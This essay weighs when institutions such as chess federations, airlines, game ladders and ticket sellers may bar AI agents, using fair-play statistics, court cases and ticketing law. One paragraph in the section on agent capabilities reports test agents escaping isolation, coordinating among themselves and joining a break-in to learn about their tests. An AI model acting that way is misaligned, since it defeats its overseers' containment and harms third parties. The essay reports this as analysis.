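# When AI Should Be Barred from Institutions Built for Humans

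## What it means to bar AI from an institution

Many institutions, including chess federations, ticket sellers, online shops, scientific conferences, patent offices and electorates, have rules that keep artificial intelligence (AI) out entirely or out of one particular role. These are exclusion rules. They are different policies with different justifications, as three examples show.

A chess player may not consult an engine during a game, where an engine is a program that calculates strong moves. A United Airlines customer may not send an AI agent to buy a ticket. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by taking actions such as browsing, buying or filing. An applicant for a United States patent may not name an AI system as the inventor.

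The chess rule bars help from any source. *Article 11* of the international chess federation (FIDE) laws, which covers players' conduct, forbids "any notes, sources of information or advice" during play, so a player breaks it by taking a hint from a friend in the audience or by looking at a phone. United's rule bars a kind of helper. A human travel agent may still book the seat, but software may not, even when the customer approves each action, according to the contract wording quoted in Schlappig's *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (2026). The inventor rule limits who can be an inventor. Under the US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), AI systems cannot be inventors, "regardless of their sophistication", but a human inventor may use one like any piece of laboratory equipment.

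Anyone who wants to bar AI from an institution has to say what would count as AI being in it. An institution here is a set of rules that gives participants roles and produces a result from what they do. A tournament produces a ranking, a ticket sale allocates seats, a review panel reaches a judgement, and an election confers a mandate. Törnberg (2026) uses the term similarly in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, which studies the rules that turn individual actions into collective outcomes.

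Törnberg also points out that institutions depend on limits that their written rules usually leave out. Scientific publishing worked partly because papers took a long time to write, researchers had reputations to lose, and two reviewers seldom made exactly the same mistakes. AI agents produce papers quickly, their operators can copy or replace them, and agents built on the same model share its errors. Many exclusion rules can therefore be seen as attempts to restore limits that came with human participants and didn't need to be written down.

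### Four ways in

AI can enter an institution openly, as a participant in its own name. Such a system is an autonomous participant if no person directs the particular act, but a human can still be responsible for it. Chess has had a procedure for open participation by computers for decades. Under FIDE's *Playing Rules for Computers*, a human operator enters the opponent's moves into the machine, plays the machine's replies on the board, and counts as "the computer's player". Everyone at the board knows that a computer is playing. Törnberg runs a scientific journal, MoltJournal, in which AI agents do the research and the reviewing, and there too a person or organisation answers for each agent.

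AI can also enter an institution as hidden help to a human participant. The same person still sits at the board or signs the review, but the institution credits that person with work the AI did. How much this matters depends on what the institution produces. A chess rating is supposed to measure a player's own ability, so hidden help makes it false. Hidden help would do much less harm to a recipe competition judged purely on taste.

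A delegated agent is an AI agent that acts for an identified person within what that person has authorised. Computer scientists and lawyers define "agent" differently, as Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. In computer science, a rational agent selects whatever action it expects to do best on some measure of performance, and the definition does not require it to act for anyone else. In law, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, who has consented to this, who keeps a right of control, and whose legal relations the agent's acts can change. A delegated agent roughly fits the legal definition, but Desai and Riedl argue against applying agency law to it directly, because software does not respond to incentives and penalties as an employee does. They instead use agency law as a list of harms to prevent.

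This route differs from others because the AI acts through a human who already has every right to be there. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents on platforms, makes this point about user accounts. When an agent works inside a customer's account, the dispute is over whether she may choose how to use rights she already has, since the agent is not necessarily a new merchant or a rival app. Barring the agent restricts the customer, so it requires a different reason from the one that would justify keeping out a stranger.

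The line between delegated agents and autonomous participants is blurred. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of capacities, such as planning, learning and working without outside control, each of which comes in degrees. For now, they write, humans mostly set the goals, and the systems choose sub-goals and plans. A user who tells an agent to buy a particular seat on a particular flight has directed that purchase. It is harder to say the same of any one purchase in Desai and Riedl's example, where a user asks for a two-week trip to Bora Bora with "some beach time but also some cool experiences" and leaves most of the choices to the agent.

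Last, someone may claim a legal status for an AI system, such as that of inventor. Unlike in the other cases, the system need not do anything inside the institution. The dispute is over whether something that is not a person can hold a title and its rights and duties, and refusing the title does not stop anyone from using the system as a tool.

### Status rules, conduct rules and milder measures

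Exclusion rules come in two main types. A status rule, such as "inventors must be natural persons" or United's ban, depends on what the participant is. A conduct rule, such as "do not evade the purchase limit" or the chess ban on outside advice, depends on what is done, regardless of who or what does it.

Conduct rules are attractive because they cover humans who do the same damage as machines and spare machines that do none. But they work only if someone can see the conduct, and a chess arbiter cannot see advice. Because an arbiter can see a phone, FIDE also prohibits any electronic device in the playing venue that the arbiter has not approved. In practice, much of the enforcement of the ban on advice depends on the ban on devices.

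Status rules avoid that problem but have another, because they must define what they exclude. A narrow definition misses some of what the rule was meant to exclude, while a broad one covers things that nobody was worried about. United's definition, for example, covers software that merely helps a passenger "discover" or "search for" a flight, and Schlappig notes that it could apply to tools that look for seats bookable with miles.

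An institution that does not want to ban AI outright has several milder measures to choose from.

- A disclosure rule admits AI on condition that its use is declared. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, want disclosure in both directions: agents would identify themselves and the people who authorised them, and websites would publish which agents they block and why. Where a human could have browsed anonymously, the agent would show only that it has authorisation, without giving a name.
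- Registration admits AI systems entered on a list and bars the rest.
- A cap limits quantity. The usual form is a per-person limit, such as six tickets or one vote, and it is only as good as the institution's ability to count persons. One actor posing as many to get round the limit is carrying out a Sybil attack.
- A fee makes volume expensive, and it need not involve money. Törnberg proposes that those who operate research agents earn credits by reviewing papers adequately and spend credits to submit them, at a price that reflects how much evaluation a submission needs. Törnberg also sees how this could go wrong, through superficial reviews, collusion, and newcomers who cannot afford to start.

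Pattison and colleagues hold that a website should restrict agents only to meet a concrete risk, and then by the least restrictive means that works. On that view, a ban is justified only once disclosure, registration, caps and fees have all proved inadequate. This seems a fair demand of a company that millions of people have to deal with, and Pattison and colleagues say they argue from the consumer's side. It is much less obvious that a chess club owes anyone such a justification, since people join a club to play under its rules and can start another.

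### What AI agents can do in late 2026

Most rules against automation on the web were written for scripts, simple programs that fetch pages in a fixed pattern, usually much faster than a person could. A site could post a file, robots.txt, asking automated visitors to stay out of certain pages, and could spot many of those that ignored it by their request rates and other technical traces. An AI agent, by contrast, reads a page, decides what to do next, and clicks through an ordinary browser, often one in which its user has already logged in. Pattison and colleagues date the change to late 2025 and describe agents that can search, negotiate and buy for their users, and that can avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that gave earlier bots away. Many consumers use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots to research products and make purchases, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans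 AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026). Agents can also work in large groups, and not always on the task they were given. Törnberg recounts how, in July 2026, some 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks, supposedly in isolation, found a channel to one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 of them joined a break-in at Hugging Face, an AI company, to learn about the tests they were taking. A simple "no bots" rule puts a price-scraping script, an agent running a customer's errand and a swarm like that one in the same category, and the old detection methods no longer reliably distinguish agents from people.

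### Four questions to put to a reason

An institution that excludes AI nearly always gives a reason. Four questions help to show whether the reason is coherent:

1. Does it follow from what the institution is for?
2. Does it pass the substitution test, or else explain why humans are different?
3. Does it still hold if AI becomes better than humans at the task?
4. Can the institution enforce the rule without shutting out the humans it is meant to protect?

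A reason for barring AI can follow from an institution's purpose and still be too narrow to justify the whole rule. United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives as one reason that a human must confirm at check-in that the bags contain nothing banned, such as explosives. That reason is closely tied to what an airline does, and it is a good one for keeping agents away from that confirmation, but it does not support banning them from searching for fares. United's other reasons, about passwords and unintended purchases, need to be judged separately. Pattison and colleagues warn that a company may cite security when it really wants to keep a rival's agent away from its customers. A rule that is broader than its stated reason does not prove such a motive, but it is a sensible place to start looking for one.

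Under the substitution test, we ask whether an act would still be objectionable if humans did it at the same speed and in the same volume. If it would, the objection is to the act, and a conduct rule will usually fit better than a status rule. Server load is the clearest example. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), which Pattison and colleagues discuss, a court stopped a company whose automated crawler accounted for about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. People reloading pages at that rate would have burdened the same servers. Other objections disappear once humans take the machine's place, and then someone has to explain what the humans were contributing. This is easy for an online support group, because members come to talk to people who have been through the same thing, which even a fluent machine has not. Pattison and colleagues accept spaces of this kind as legitimate exceptions.

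Sometimes the test gives the opposite result, and the human substitute is more objectionable than the machine. A subscription service can reasonably stop a customer from lending a password to a friend, because the friend gets for free what they would otherwise have paid for. Pattison and colleagues argue that an AI agent gets no such private benefit and would never have been a paying customer. That is true of the software, but less clearly true of the company that runs it, which may gain data and a position between the service and its customers. Pattison and colleagues would say that an agent exceeds its authority if it collects training data for its maker, but the service has no easy way to check whether it does.

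Reasons for barring AI that depend on its current limits do not last long. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) reported computer scientist James Zou's view that AI excels at finding gaps in papers but that judgement calls still need humans. By October, Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard had a working paper, which Törnberg cites, titled *AI article reviews dominate human peer reviews at their best*. A journal that bars AI reviewers because their judgement is poor should be ready to drop the rule when their judgement improves, and would do well to state in advance what evidence would suffice. Concern about independence is a more lasting reason, because five reviews from copies of one model may provide little more evidence than one review, however good the model is. The case for the chess federation's ban even grows stronger as engines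 improve, because secret help becomes more valuable.

Otherwise coherent rules against AI tend to fail at enforcement. At a chess tournament, the arbiter may have a player's clothes, bags and body inspected, in private, by someone of the player's own gender. This is intrusive, but it happens in one building, and an honest player who puts up with it gets to play. A website can't inspect its customers this way. If an agent works through the customer's own browser and moves the mouse as a customer would, a filter strict enough to stop the agent will also stop some customers. A personhood credential, a digital token showing that its holder is a distinct human without revealing which one, can expose a thousand fake customers, but it can't stop a real customer from obtaining one honestly and then letting an agent do the shopping.

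## Chess and other contests of skill

A chess tournament exists to find out who plays best and to let people watch them play. Both purposes depend on the players finding their own moves. Secret help from an engine distorts the cheat's rating and the final standings of everyone the cheat beat. The error then spreads, because each player's rating depends on the ratings of their opponents.

People hold chess tournaments to see which moves the human players can find, so better moves from a machine would not serve that purpose. A hospital, by contrast, would benefit from a machine that reads scans better than its doctors because it needs accurate readings.

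This is a good reason to ban hidden help, but a weaker one to exclude a machine that enters under its own name, since the results would then measure the machine quite accurately. Chess has had to deal with both hidden help and openly entered machines.

### What FIDE punishes

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) define cheating as either deliberately breaking the ban on devices and outside advice during a game or manipulating competitions. Manipulation includes match-fixing, playing under a false identity, and "sandbagging", which means playing badly on purpose to lower one's rating and enter a later event with an advantage. Most of these offences don't require a computer. FIDE is protecting results that reflect how well two people played, and engines are one of several threats to those results.

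Bringing a phone into the playing hall or refusing a search is a separate, lesser violation. In online events, an arbiter can penalise a player for disconnecting or for playing without a camera, but FIDE does not assume cheating from either alone.

Anyone with a FIDE identity number can file a written complaint, and arbiters or FIDE's Fair Play Commission can also start a case. A panel of up to three commission members examines the physical, observational and statistical evidence and may ask grandmasters for an opinion. If the panel agrees unanimously that there was no cheating, or too little evidence of it, the case ends. Otherwise, the commission votes on whether to send the case to a separate Ethics and Disciplinary Commission for judgement, but only after the accused player has had a chance to reply in writing.

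Physical evidence is hard to get when people play from home. FIDE (2021) lets arbiters in supervised online events require players to share their screen and show their surroundings and the list of programs running on their computer. Organisers must first take legal advice on privacy and child safeguarding. These checks would miss a second computer just out of the camera's view, so evidence of cheating must come largely from the moves themselves.

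### How statistics can expose an engine

The statistical method compares how often a player chose the same move as an engine to how often an honest player of the same rating would have done so.

Suppose a player makes 200 moves in a tournament, not counting memorised openings. An analyst runs an engine on each position to find the engine's top move. A model built from many earlier games then estimates how likely a player of that rating is to choose the same move. The probability varies by position, since almost anyone will recapture a queen but few will find a quiet sacrifice. Adding up the probabilities gives the expected number of moves that match the engine's.

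Say the expected number is 100 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that each position was an even chance. The standard deviation, which measures how far honest results typically stray from the expected number, is then the square root of 200 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 7.07. The test score is

z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation.

A player who agreed with the engine 130 times has a z-score of 30 / 7.07, or 4.24. With 136 agreements it would be 5.09.

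FIDE currently approves only one method, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, which combines three such tests. The first counts how often the player's moves match the engine's top choice. The second also counts moves that the engine rates equal to its top choice, and the third measures how much worse the player's moves were, on average, than the engine's choices. A combined z-score above 4.25 online or 5.00 over the board creates a presumption of cheating, which the player must rebut in disciplinary proceedings. FIDE may also use a score of 2.50 or more to support other evidence.

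The thresholds need to be this high because FIDE rates a great many games. If 100,000 honest performances follow the normal distribution, this is how many would exceed each score by luck:

| z-score above | Honest performances flagged, per 100,000 | FIDE's use of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | about 620 | supports other evidence |
| 3.00 | about 135 | none |
| 4.00 | about 3 | none |
| 4.25 | about 1 | presumption of cheating online |
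| 5.00 | about 0.03 | presumption of cheating over the board |

The chance that a player with a one-in-100,000 score is innocent depends on how common cheating is and how many cheats the test catches, so it can be much higher than one in 100,000. Given the observed rate of online cheating, FIDE puts the odds against fair play at its online threshold at about 1,000 to 1. Those odds are about right if one performance in a hundred involves cheating and nearly every cheat exceeds the threshold, because about 1,000 cheats and one honest player would then exceed it in every 100,000 performances. But if nine cheats in ten escape by consulting an engine for only a few moves, the odds fall to about 100 to 1. FIDE sets a higher threshold for over-the-board play because cheating is rarer there.

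The calculation also assumes that the rating is right. A teenager who has improved a lot since their last rated event will agree with the engine more often than the model predicts, and so will look suspicious without having cheated. About 620 in 100,000 honest performances also reach a score of 2.50, so the 2.50 rule is reasonable only if the other evidence is independent of the player's strong result, such as a phone found in a toilet. An opponent's feeling that the player was too good is mostly the same evidence counted twice. FIDE partly guards against this by treating a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it rests only on an unsupported assumption that someone is playing above their rating.

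Players and officials who accuse someone of cheating without grounds for reasonable suspicion can face proceedings, though FIDE lets players report suspicions privately to an arbiter during an event. People have disagreed about how far to protect the accused. FIDE's *Table of Changes* (2024) records that a comment in the previous regulations weighed the right to a level playing field against the right to privacy and to play "without undue psychological distress", and gave priority to privacy when an allegation was unfounded. FIDE deleted the comment in 2024, giving only the explanation "Deleted on request", but kept the offence of making unfounded accusations.

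The best-known dispute suggests that the rule against reckless or unfounded accusations may do little to protect a player under suspicion. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, withdrew from a tournament in September 2022 after losing to Hans Niemann, and later that month accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating over the board, and FIDE's investigators found no statistical evidence that he had. In December 2023 FIDE's ethics commission fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason, but cleared him of making a reckless or unfounded accusation. The commission and the investigators can both be right, because a reasonable suspicion can still be false. But by the time of the ruling, Niemann had spent more than a year under an accusation that the evidence did not support.

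### A program in the Dutch championship

Detection is unnecessary when a program enters openly. In May 2000 the Dutch chess federation let the program Fritz SSS* play in its national championship against eleven humans. *Dutch Championship with Fritz* (Friedel, 2000) lists the terms. Fritz could become Dutch champion but could not win prize money. If it tied for first place with one human, the human would take the title, and if it tied with several, they would play off without it, because computers have an advantage in faster games. Its programmer, Frans Morsch, operated it, and it had to play without its endgame modules.

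Fritz was strong, but not far stronger than the rest of the field. Its estimated rating was 2640, against 2646 for Loek van Wely and 2643 for Jeroen Piket. Even so, Paul van der Sterren, a former champion, refused to play it and forfeited the game. Manuel Bosboom played it in the second round and resigned after four moves.

Van Wely won the title with 8½ points out of 11. Fritz scored 7 and shared third place, according to the standings in *Dutch Championship Tournament*. Two of those points came from Van der Sterren and Bosboom, who did not contest their games. In the other nine games, Fritz won three, drew four and lost two. Max Euwe Centrum's *Fritz zorgt voor opwinding bij Nederlands kampioenschap* (2020) recounts that players with experience against computers kept the position closed, and that Fritz then shuffled its pieces about clumsily.

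The surviving accounts record the refusals to play Fritz more fully than the reasons for them, but Van der Sterren clearly objected on principle. Asked what he would have done if playing Fritz could have made him champion, he replied, "Precisely in that case, I wouldn't have played." The objectors can't have feared hidden help, because everyone knew Fritz was a computer program. It was also beatable and could not take their money. Its entry helped to raise the first prize to 40,000 guilders, thanks to ChessBase, the company that supplied the program.

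One likely objection is that Fritz should not have been eligible for the title, because a national championship is meant to find the best of the country's own players and Fritz was not one of them. A Belgian grandmaster rated 2640 could not have become Dutch champion either, though the games would have measured the Belgian's skill well. This objection would justify withholding the title while still letting the program play. FIDE's rules for computers are roughly similar, since they allow machines in human tournaments to receive only special computer prizes.

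The other possible objection is to playing a computer at all. Some players may think of serious chess as something two people do together, which a computer would spoil whatever the prize. This would explain a refusal to play better than a concern about the title does. Van Wely's view seems to have been closer to the concern about the title. He said it would have been awful if Fritz had become champion, though he minded less than the others did, and he played it anyway.

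Fritz's entry distorted the ranking because the protests gave it two free points that no human rival could count on. It finished level with Van der Sterren and Sergei Tiviakov. An organiser who admits a machine over the players' objections therefore risks a less accurate ranking even if the machine plays fairly.

A far stronger program would have done less harm to the ranking of the humans. In an event where everyone plays everyone, an engine that beats all its opponents takes one point from each and leaves their order unchanged. It would do more harm in a knockout, where it would eliminate whoever happened to meet it. In either format, humans could at best come second, and few people enter a championship for that. The usual claim that a superior machine destroys the measurement is therefore true of secret help but only sometimes true of open entry. The main loss from open entry is that humans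 no longer have a title to play for.

### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move, and they send their moves by post or, now, through a server. Their world body, the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), allows engines, so its championships show what happens when there is no ban and all players have the same help.

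Few games in the world correspondence chess finals now produce a winner. In the first final, which began in 1950, 25.9% of games ended in draws, according to tables kept by the Correspondence Chess League of America. The figure was 43.8% in the 14th final, which began in 1994, 67.6% in the 18th, and 93.4% in the 30th, which ended in 2019. In the 32nd final, from 2020 to 2022, 119 of 136 games were draws. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and without that player's games, 116 of 120 were draws. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found just one ordinary win among those 120.

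*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws and 10 wins in the next final. All ten wins came about because a former champion, Aleksandr Dronov, died during the event. The ten players who gained those wins share the world title. The other six drew all their games, including those against Dronov, and missed out. ICCF has since changed its rules so that a dead player's unfinished games usually go to adjudication.

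The federation could find only 15 qualified players willing to take part in the 34th final, instead of 17. Tani (2026) reported in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that 54% of the games had finished by August 2026, all of them draws.

Chess is unusually likely to stop distinguishing between players when they all use equally strong engines, because it allows draws and is probably a draw with best play. In a game that always produces a winner, equal engines would still yield a ranking, but it might mostly reflect luck or expensive hardware. Draws at least make it obvious that the contest no longer distinguishes between the people playing.

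Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with two wins and fourteen draws, and one of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes what a human could still add a few years earlier. In one game, the engines of the time recommended castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that his opponent could draw that endgame with a blockade, so he chose a rook move instead and won. A person willing to do the research could find the winning idea, which lay too far ahead for the engines.

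Edwards thinks that newer engines, which use neural networks to evaluate positions, have closed most of these gaps. Edwards thinks the main hope left to humans may be long manoeuvres in positions where the pawns are locked and a small advantage can grow over dozens of moves. Edwards tried this in the final against Sergey Osipov, with a four-step plan to lure a black pawn down the board. After more than forty moves of manoeuvring, the pawn was only partway there. Forcing it further would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is enough for a draw under the rules of chess. Edwards changed course and the game was drawn. The account is thoughtful and Edwards knows the game at its highest level, but the main example is a plan that failed.

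ICCF has looked for ways to make the human player matter again. Its *Prediction Criterion System* (2024) describes a tie-break that rewards players for predicting their opponents' moves. With each move from 11 to 40, a player must enter at least one conditional move, of the form "if you play this, I reply with that". Each correct prediction earns a point. If the game is drawn, the player with more correct predictions gets a tie-break point, and Black gets it if the predictions are level. Marjan Šemrl, a former world champion who devised the system, contrasts it with starting the engine, "walking the dog for a few hours", and sending in whatever move the engine has calculated.

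Every game finished by then in the test tournament was a draw, but the players differed in how well they predicted their opponents' moves. Those differences may not reflect human skill, because if both players use similar engines, the obvious way to predict an opponent is to run the engine for longer. ICCF hopes that players will look for moves outside the computer's suggestions to surprise each other. That is plausible when several moves are equally safe, though software could in principle learn an opponent's habits too.

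ICCF (2026) also requires more wins than losses for promotion to a higher section in its own events, except where the prediction tie-break is used. A third experiment starts games from the kind of lopsided openings that organisers of engine matches use to avoid draws. Harvey Williamson, one of the players, wrote in Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) of enjoying a tournament "where 99% of the games will not be draws". These openings make wins possible again, but they may only decide which engine wins.

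Under the 2026 rules, any event that counts towards ICCF ratings must allow computers. Clubs can still ban engines in other events. CCLA, for example, runs "Traditional" games, in which players may consult books and databases but not engines, and "Advanced" games, in which they may also use engines. It is hard to see how anyone could enforce the ban in games that people play at home over many months. ICCF no longer requires players in rated events to find their own moves, but it still forbids one person to hold several accounts under different names, "whether run manually and/or automatically".

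The draws have not driven people away, either. Entries to the preliminary round of the world championship rose from 180 in 2025 to 221 in 2026, although entries to another class of ICCF tournament fell by about 8% between 2024 and 2025. People can apparently still enjoy a contest that has lost most of its ability to rank its best players.

### Bots on the ladder and AI in programming contests

Online games have to deal with both declared and hidden bots. Smogon is a fan community that organises competitive Pokémon, mostly on Pokémon Showdown, a free site where players battle and climb a ranking called the ladder. In October 2026, after several bots had done well on the ladders, it published its *Initial policy on bots*. Its staff think that bots are inevitable and would rather work with their developers than have them operate in secret. They will therefore require bots to be registered, much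 as Wikipedia requires approval for automated editors, and anyone who runs an unregistered bot will risk a ban. Players will be able to choose whether to face bots. Using AI for help in a tournament brings an immediate ban under an existing rule against "ghosting", which means taking advice during a match.

The policy is more selective than a general ban because the ladder serves several purposes. It gives people human opponents and supplies the usage statistics that Smogon uses to sort Pokémon into competitive tiers. Good ladder results also qualify players to vote on whether to ban a Pokémon that may be too strong. A bot that plays thousands of games could therefore shift the tiers or gain its owner a vote, even if it were no better than an average player and everyone knew it was a bot. Smogon lists voting requirements, usage statistics and general ladder play as functions that "by definition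 have to be human based". The reason for keeping bots out of the first two is closer to the reason for keeping them out of a census or an election than to a concern about measuring skill.

Smogon had not settled the details when it announced the policy. A register that relies on owners to declare their bots will not by itself find undeclared ones, but it can immediately give honest developers a legitimate way to take part. That also makes an undeclared bot easier to condemn.

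Programming contests have based their limits on AI on which part of the work the contest tests. Codeforces, a site that holds frequent online contests, barred contestants from using AI to solve problems in September 2024. It made exceptions for translating the problem statement and for minor code completion, as long as the contestant works out the core logic. Both exceptions make sense, since the contest tests the ability to devise algorithms, and contestants should not lose marks for poor English. But the second is hard to apply, because a tool that completes a line of code can often complete the whole function, and no one is watching the contestant's screen.

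The 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a competition for university teams, kept AI systems out of the students' ranking. An OpenAI system worked on the same problems under the same time limit and solved all twelve, while the best student team solved eleven. Spectators could compare humans and machines, and a student team could still win the title. The Dutch federation could have made a similar arrangement in 2000. That might have avoided most of the trouble, though probably not Van der Sterren's refusal if the humans still had to play the machine.

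### Can a rule be essential to a game?

All of this assumes that someone can tell which skills a contest is supposed to measure. The United States Supreme Court considered that question in *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001). Casey Martin, a professional golfer with a circulatory disorder that made walking painful and dangerous, asked to use a cart, but the tour required players to walk. Disability law entitled him to a reasonable modification of the rules unless it would "fundamentally alter the nature" of the event.

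Martin won seven to two. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, held that the essence of golf is shot-making, which means getting the ball from the tee into the hole in as few strokes as possible. He said a change could be fundamental in two ways. It could affect such an essential part of the game that it would be unacceptable even if it applied to everyone equally, as doubling the size of the hole might, or it could be a smaller change that gave one player an advantage over the others. The tour argued that fatigue from walking is part of the test, but the trial court had found that this fatigue was slight and that Martin suffered more fatigue with a cart than the other players did without one.

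An engine in over-the-board chess fails the first of these tests, because choosing moves is central to chess, roughly as shot-making is to golf. Other kinds of machine pass both. FIDE already lets an assistant move the pieces for a player who cannot, so a robot arm that did the same job should be acceptable. A program that read the opponent's moves aloud to a blind player would also leave the choice of moves to the player, and the arbiter should inspect and approve it. The principle of measuring human skill thus supports a ban on advice more strongly than a ban on AI.

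Justice Antonin Scalia, in dissent, thought the majority's whole inquiry absurd. He argued that something is essential if it is necessary to achieve some object, and a game has no object except amusement. All its rules are therefore arbitrary, and none is essential. If the tour says that its golfers walk, then that is the game it offers. By the same argument, a chess federation needs no theory of human skill to bar engines, and it would not be mistaken to admit Fritz.

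In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The most efficient way for a golfer to get the ball into the hole would be to carry it over and drop it in. The rules forbid this and require a less efficient means, and players accept the rules because without them there would be no game to play. In chess, an engine is a more efficient means of reaching checkmate, so players who want to find the moves themselves have to play without one.

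On this account, Scalia is right that the obstacles serve no purpose outside the game. But some rules are still better than others, because a rule can fail to produce the activity that the players accepted it for. This happened in correspondence chess. Its players removed one obstacle by allowing engines, saw for themselves from the results that too little was left to overcome, and are now inventing new obstacles, such as predicting an opponent's replies.

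Suits's definition may also help explain the refusals of 2000. If playing a game requires accepting its obstacles for the sake of the activity, it is doubtful that Fritz was playing one, since the program did not want the activity and had given up nothing for it. There is no sign that Van der Sterren reasoned this way, but the argument could explain why someone might refuse to play a machine that was losing games to humans. It would apply equally to a much weaker program.

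The definition leaves the choice of obstacles to the players, so it cannot show that FIDE is right and ICCF wrong. It also applies only where people have taken on the difficulty for its own sake. Fans who spend an hour refreshing a web page for concert tickets did not choose that obstacle and would gladly let software do the refreshing, so a ticket seller needs a different kind of reason to bar that software.

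## Tickets, auctions and other goods limited per person

A concert ticket admits its holder to the same seat whether a fan, a friend or a computer program bought it. The usual worry about automated buying is that someone can buy hundreds of tickets and resell them at a profit, because tickets cost less than many people would pay.

### Why sellers charge less than they could

If 30,000 people want 10,000 tickets at $100, the seller could raise the price until only 10,000 people still want one. Many performers choose not to. Some want fans on ordinary incomes in the audience, and a full arena is good publicity. Promoters also set prices months ahead, and they may worry more about empty seats than about selling out too quickly.

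Customers also resent a price that rises only because the seller is able to charge more. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm, and 82% called it unfair. A band that hopes to tour again in three years has reason to care about such reactions. A public body may simply want to keep a service affordable.

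When sellers don't use price to decide who gets the goods, they typically use a queue or a lottery, together with a per-person limit. The limit is based on a principle of equal shares, under which each person counts once, however rich or quick they are. When there are more people than tickets, not everyone can get an equal share, so sellers set a small maximum per person to give more people a chance of reaching it.

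Suppose those 10,000 tickets would resell at $250, which is $150 above the original price. If fans buy and use all the tickets, they gain $1.5 million in total. A reseller who takes 30% of the tickets gains 3,000 × $150, or $450,000 before costs, and the fans who buy from the reseller pay the full $250. That gain is the same whether the reseller used software or hired people.

Physical queues made this kind of buying expensive. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, recalls when fans spent the night outside the box office for Springsteen tickets. For someone who values an hour at $20, a gain of $150 isn't worth a wait of more than seven and a half hours. That person could also stand in only one line at a time. Touts could pay others to stand in line, but had to pay them for every hour. An online queue costs almost nothing to join, and one person can join it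 under a thousand names.

### What the BOTS Act forbids

The US *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (BOTS Act) makes it unlawful for "any person" to bypass a technological control that a ticket issuer uses to enforce posted purchase limits or protect its rules on the order of purchase. It also bans selling a ticket obtained this way if the seller took part in the bypass, could have controlled it, or knew or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It exempts software for investigating violations and for security research.

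The word "bots" appears in the BOTS Act only as the acronym in its title. A person who types in forty false names to get round the ticket limit breaks the Act, but a program that buys two tickets within the limit and gets round no control does not.

The Act could still apply to a fan's own AI agent. Suppose a seller puts a test in front of its queue to keep automated visitors out, and the agent solves it. If the test is meant to protect the order of purchase, solving it might count as circumvention, even if the agent buys only one ticket. A seller may therefore be able to turn a conduct rule into something close to a status rule by choosing controls that block all automated visitors.

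### FTC v. Key Investment Group

In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, along with some affiliated companies and three executives. Its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that they bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster between November 2022 and December 2023. The tickets cost nearly $57 million, and the defendants resold some of them for about $64 million.

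The defendants allegedly obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts over about three years, many in invented names. Flyers in Baltimore offered strangers $5 to open an account and hand over the password, and another $5 to $20 each time the account received a code for an early sale. The defendants used proxy services to hide that many orders came from the same place. Ticketmaster sometimes texts buyers a verification code, so they used SIM banks, devices that hold dozens of SIM cards, to collect these codes automatically.

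Tickets to Taylor Swift's concert in Las Vegas on 25 March 2023 were limited to six per buyer, and the defendants used 49 accounts to buy 273. Forty-nine separate fans could lawfully have bought that many, since their combined limit was 294. The purchases broke the limit only because one business was using all the accounts, which makes this a textbook Sybil attack.

The profits varied with the gap between the original price and the resale price. By the FTC's figures, the defendants gained about $534 a ticket on 2,280 Swift tickets, before other costs. They gained less than $14 a ticket on 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen concert in New Jersey, which they used 277 accounts to buy. Evading a limit is hardly worth the trouble when the gap is small.

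The defendants mainly argued that they used no bots. Key Investment Group's *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) says the Act was always "meant to prevent bad actors from using bots", and Pollstar's *Judge Says FTC BOTS Act Case Against Reseller Can Proceed* reports the company's claim that it had only human users with digital tools. Their reading of the Act had some basis, since the FTC's own explainer had said the Act "outlaws the use of computer software like bots".

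The company also argued that purchase limits apply to individuals, so the FTC was wrong to apply them to a whole company. Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* reports the company's claim that, on the FTC's view, nearly every Fortune 500 company would be breaking the law. Whom to count should depend on whom the tickets are for. If fifty employees each buy six tickets for their own families, fifty people have had their share. If they buy for the employer to resell, it makes more sense to count the employer. The argument is also a weak defense of accounts in the names of people who don't exist.

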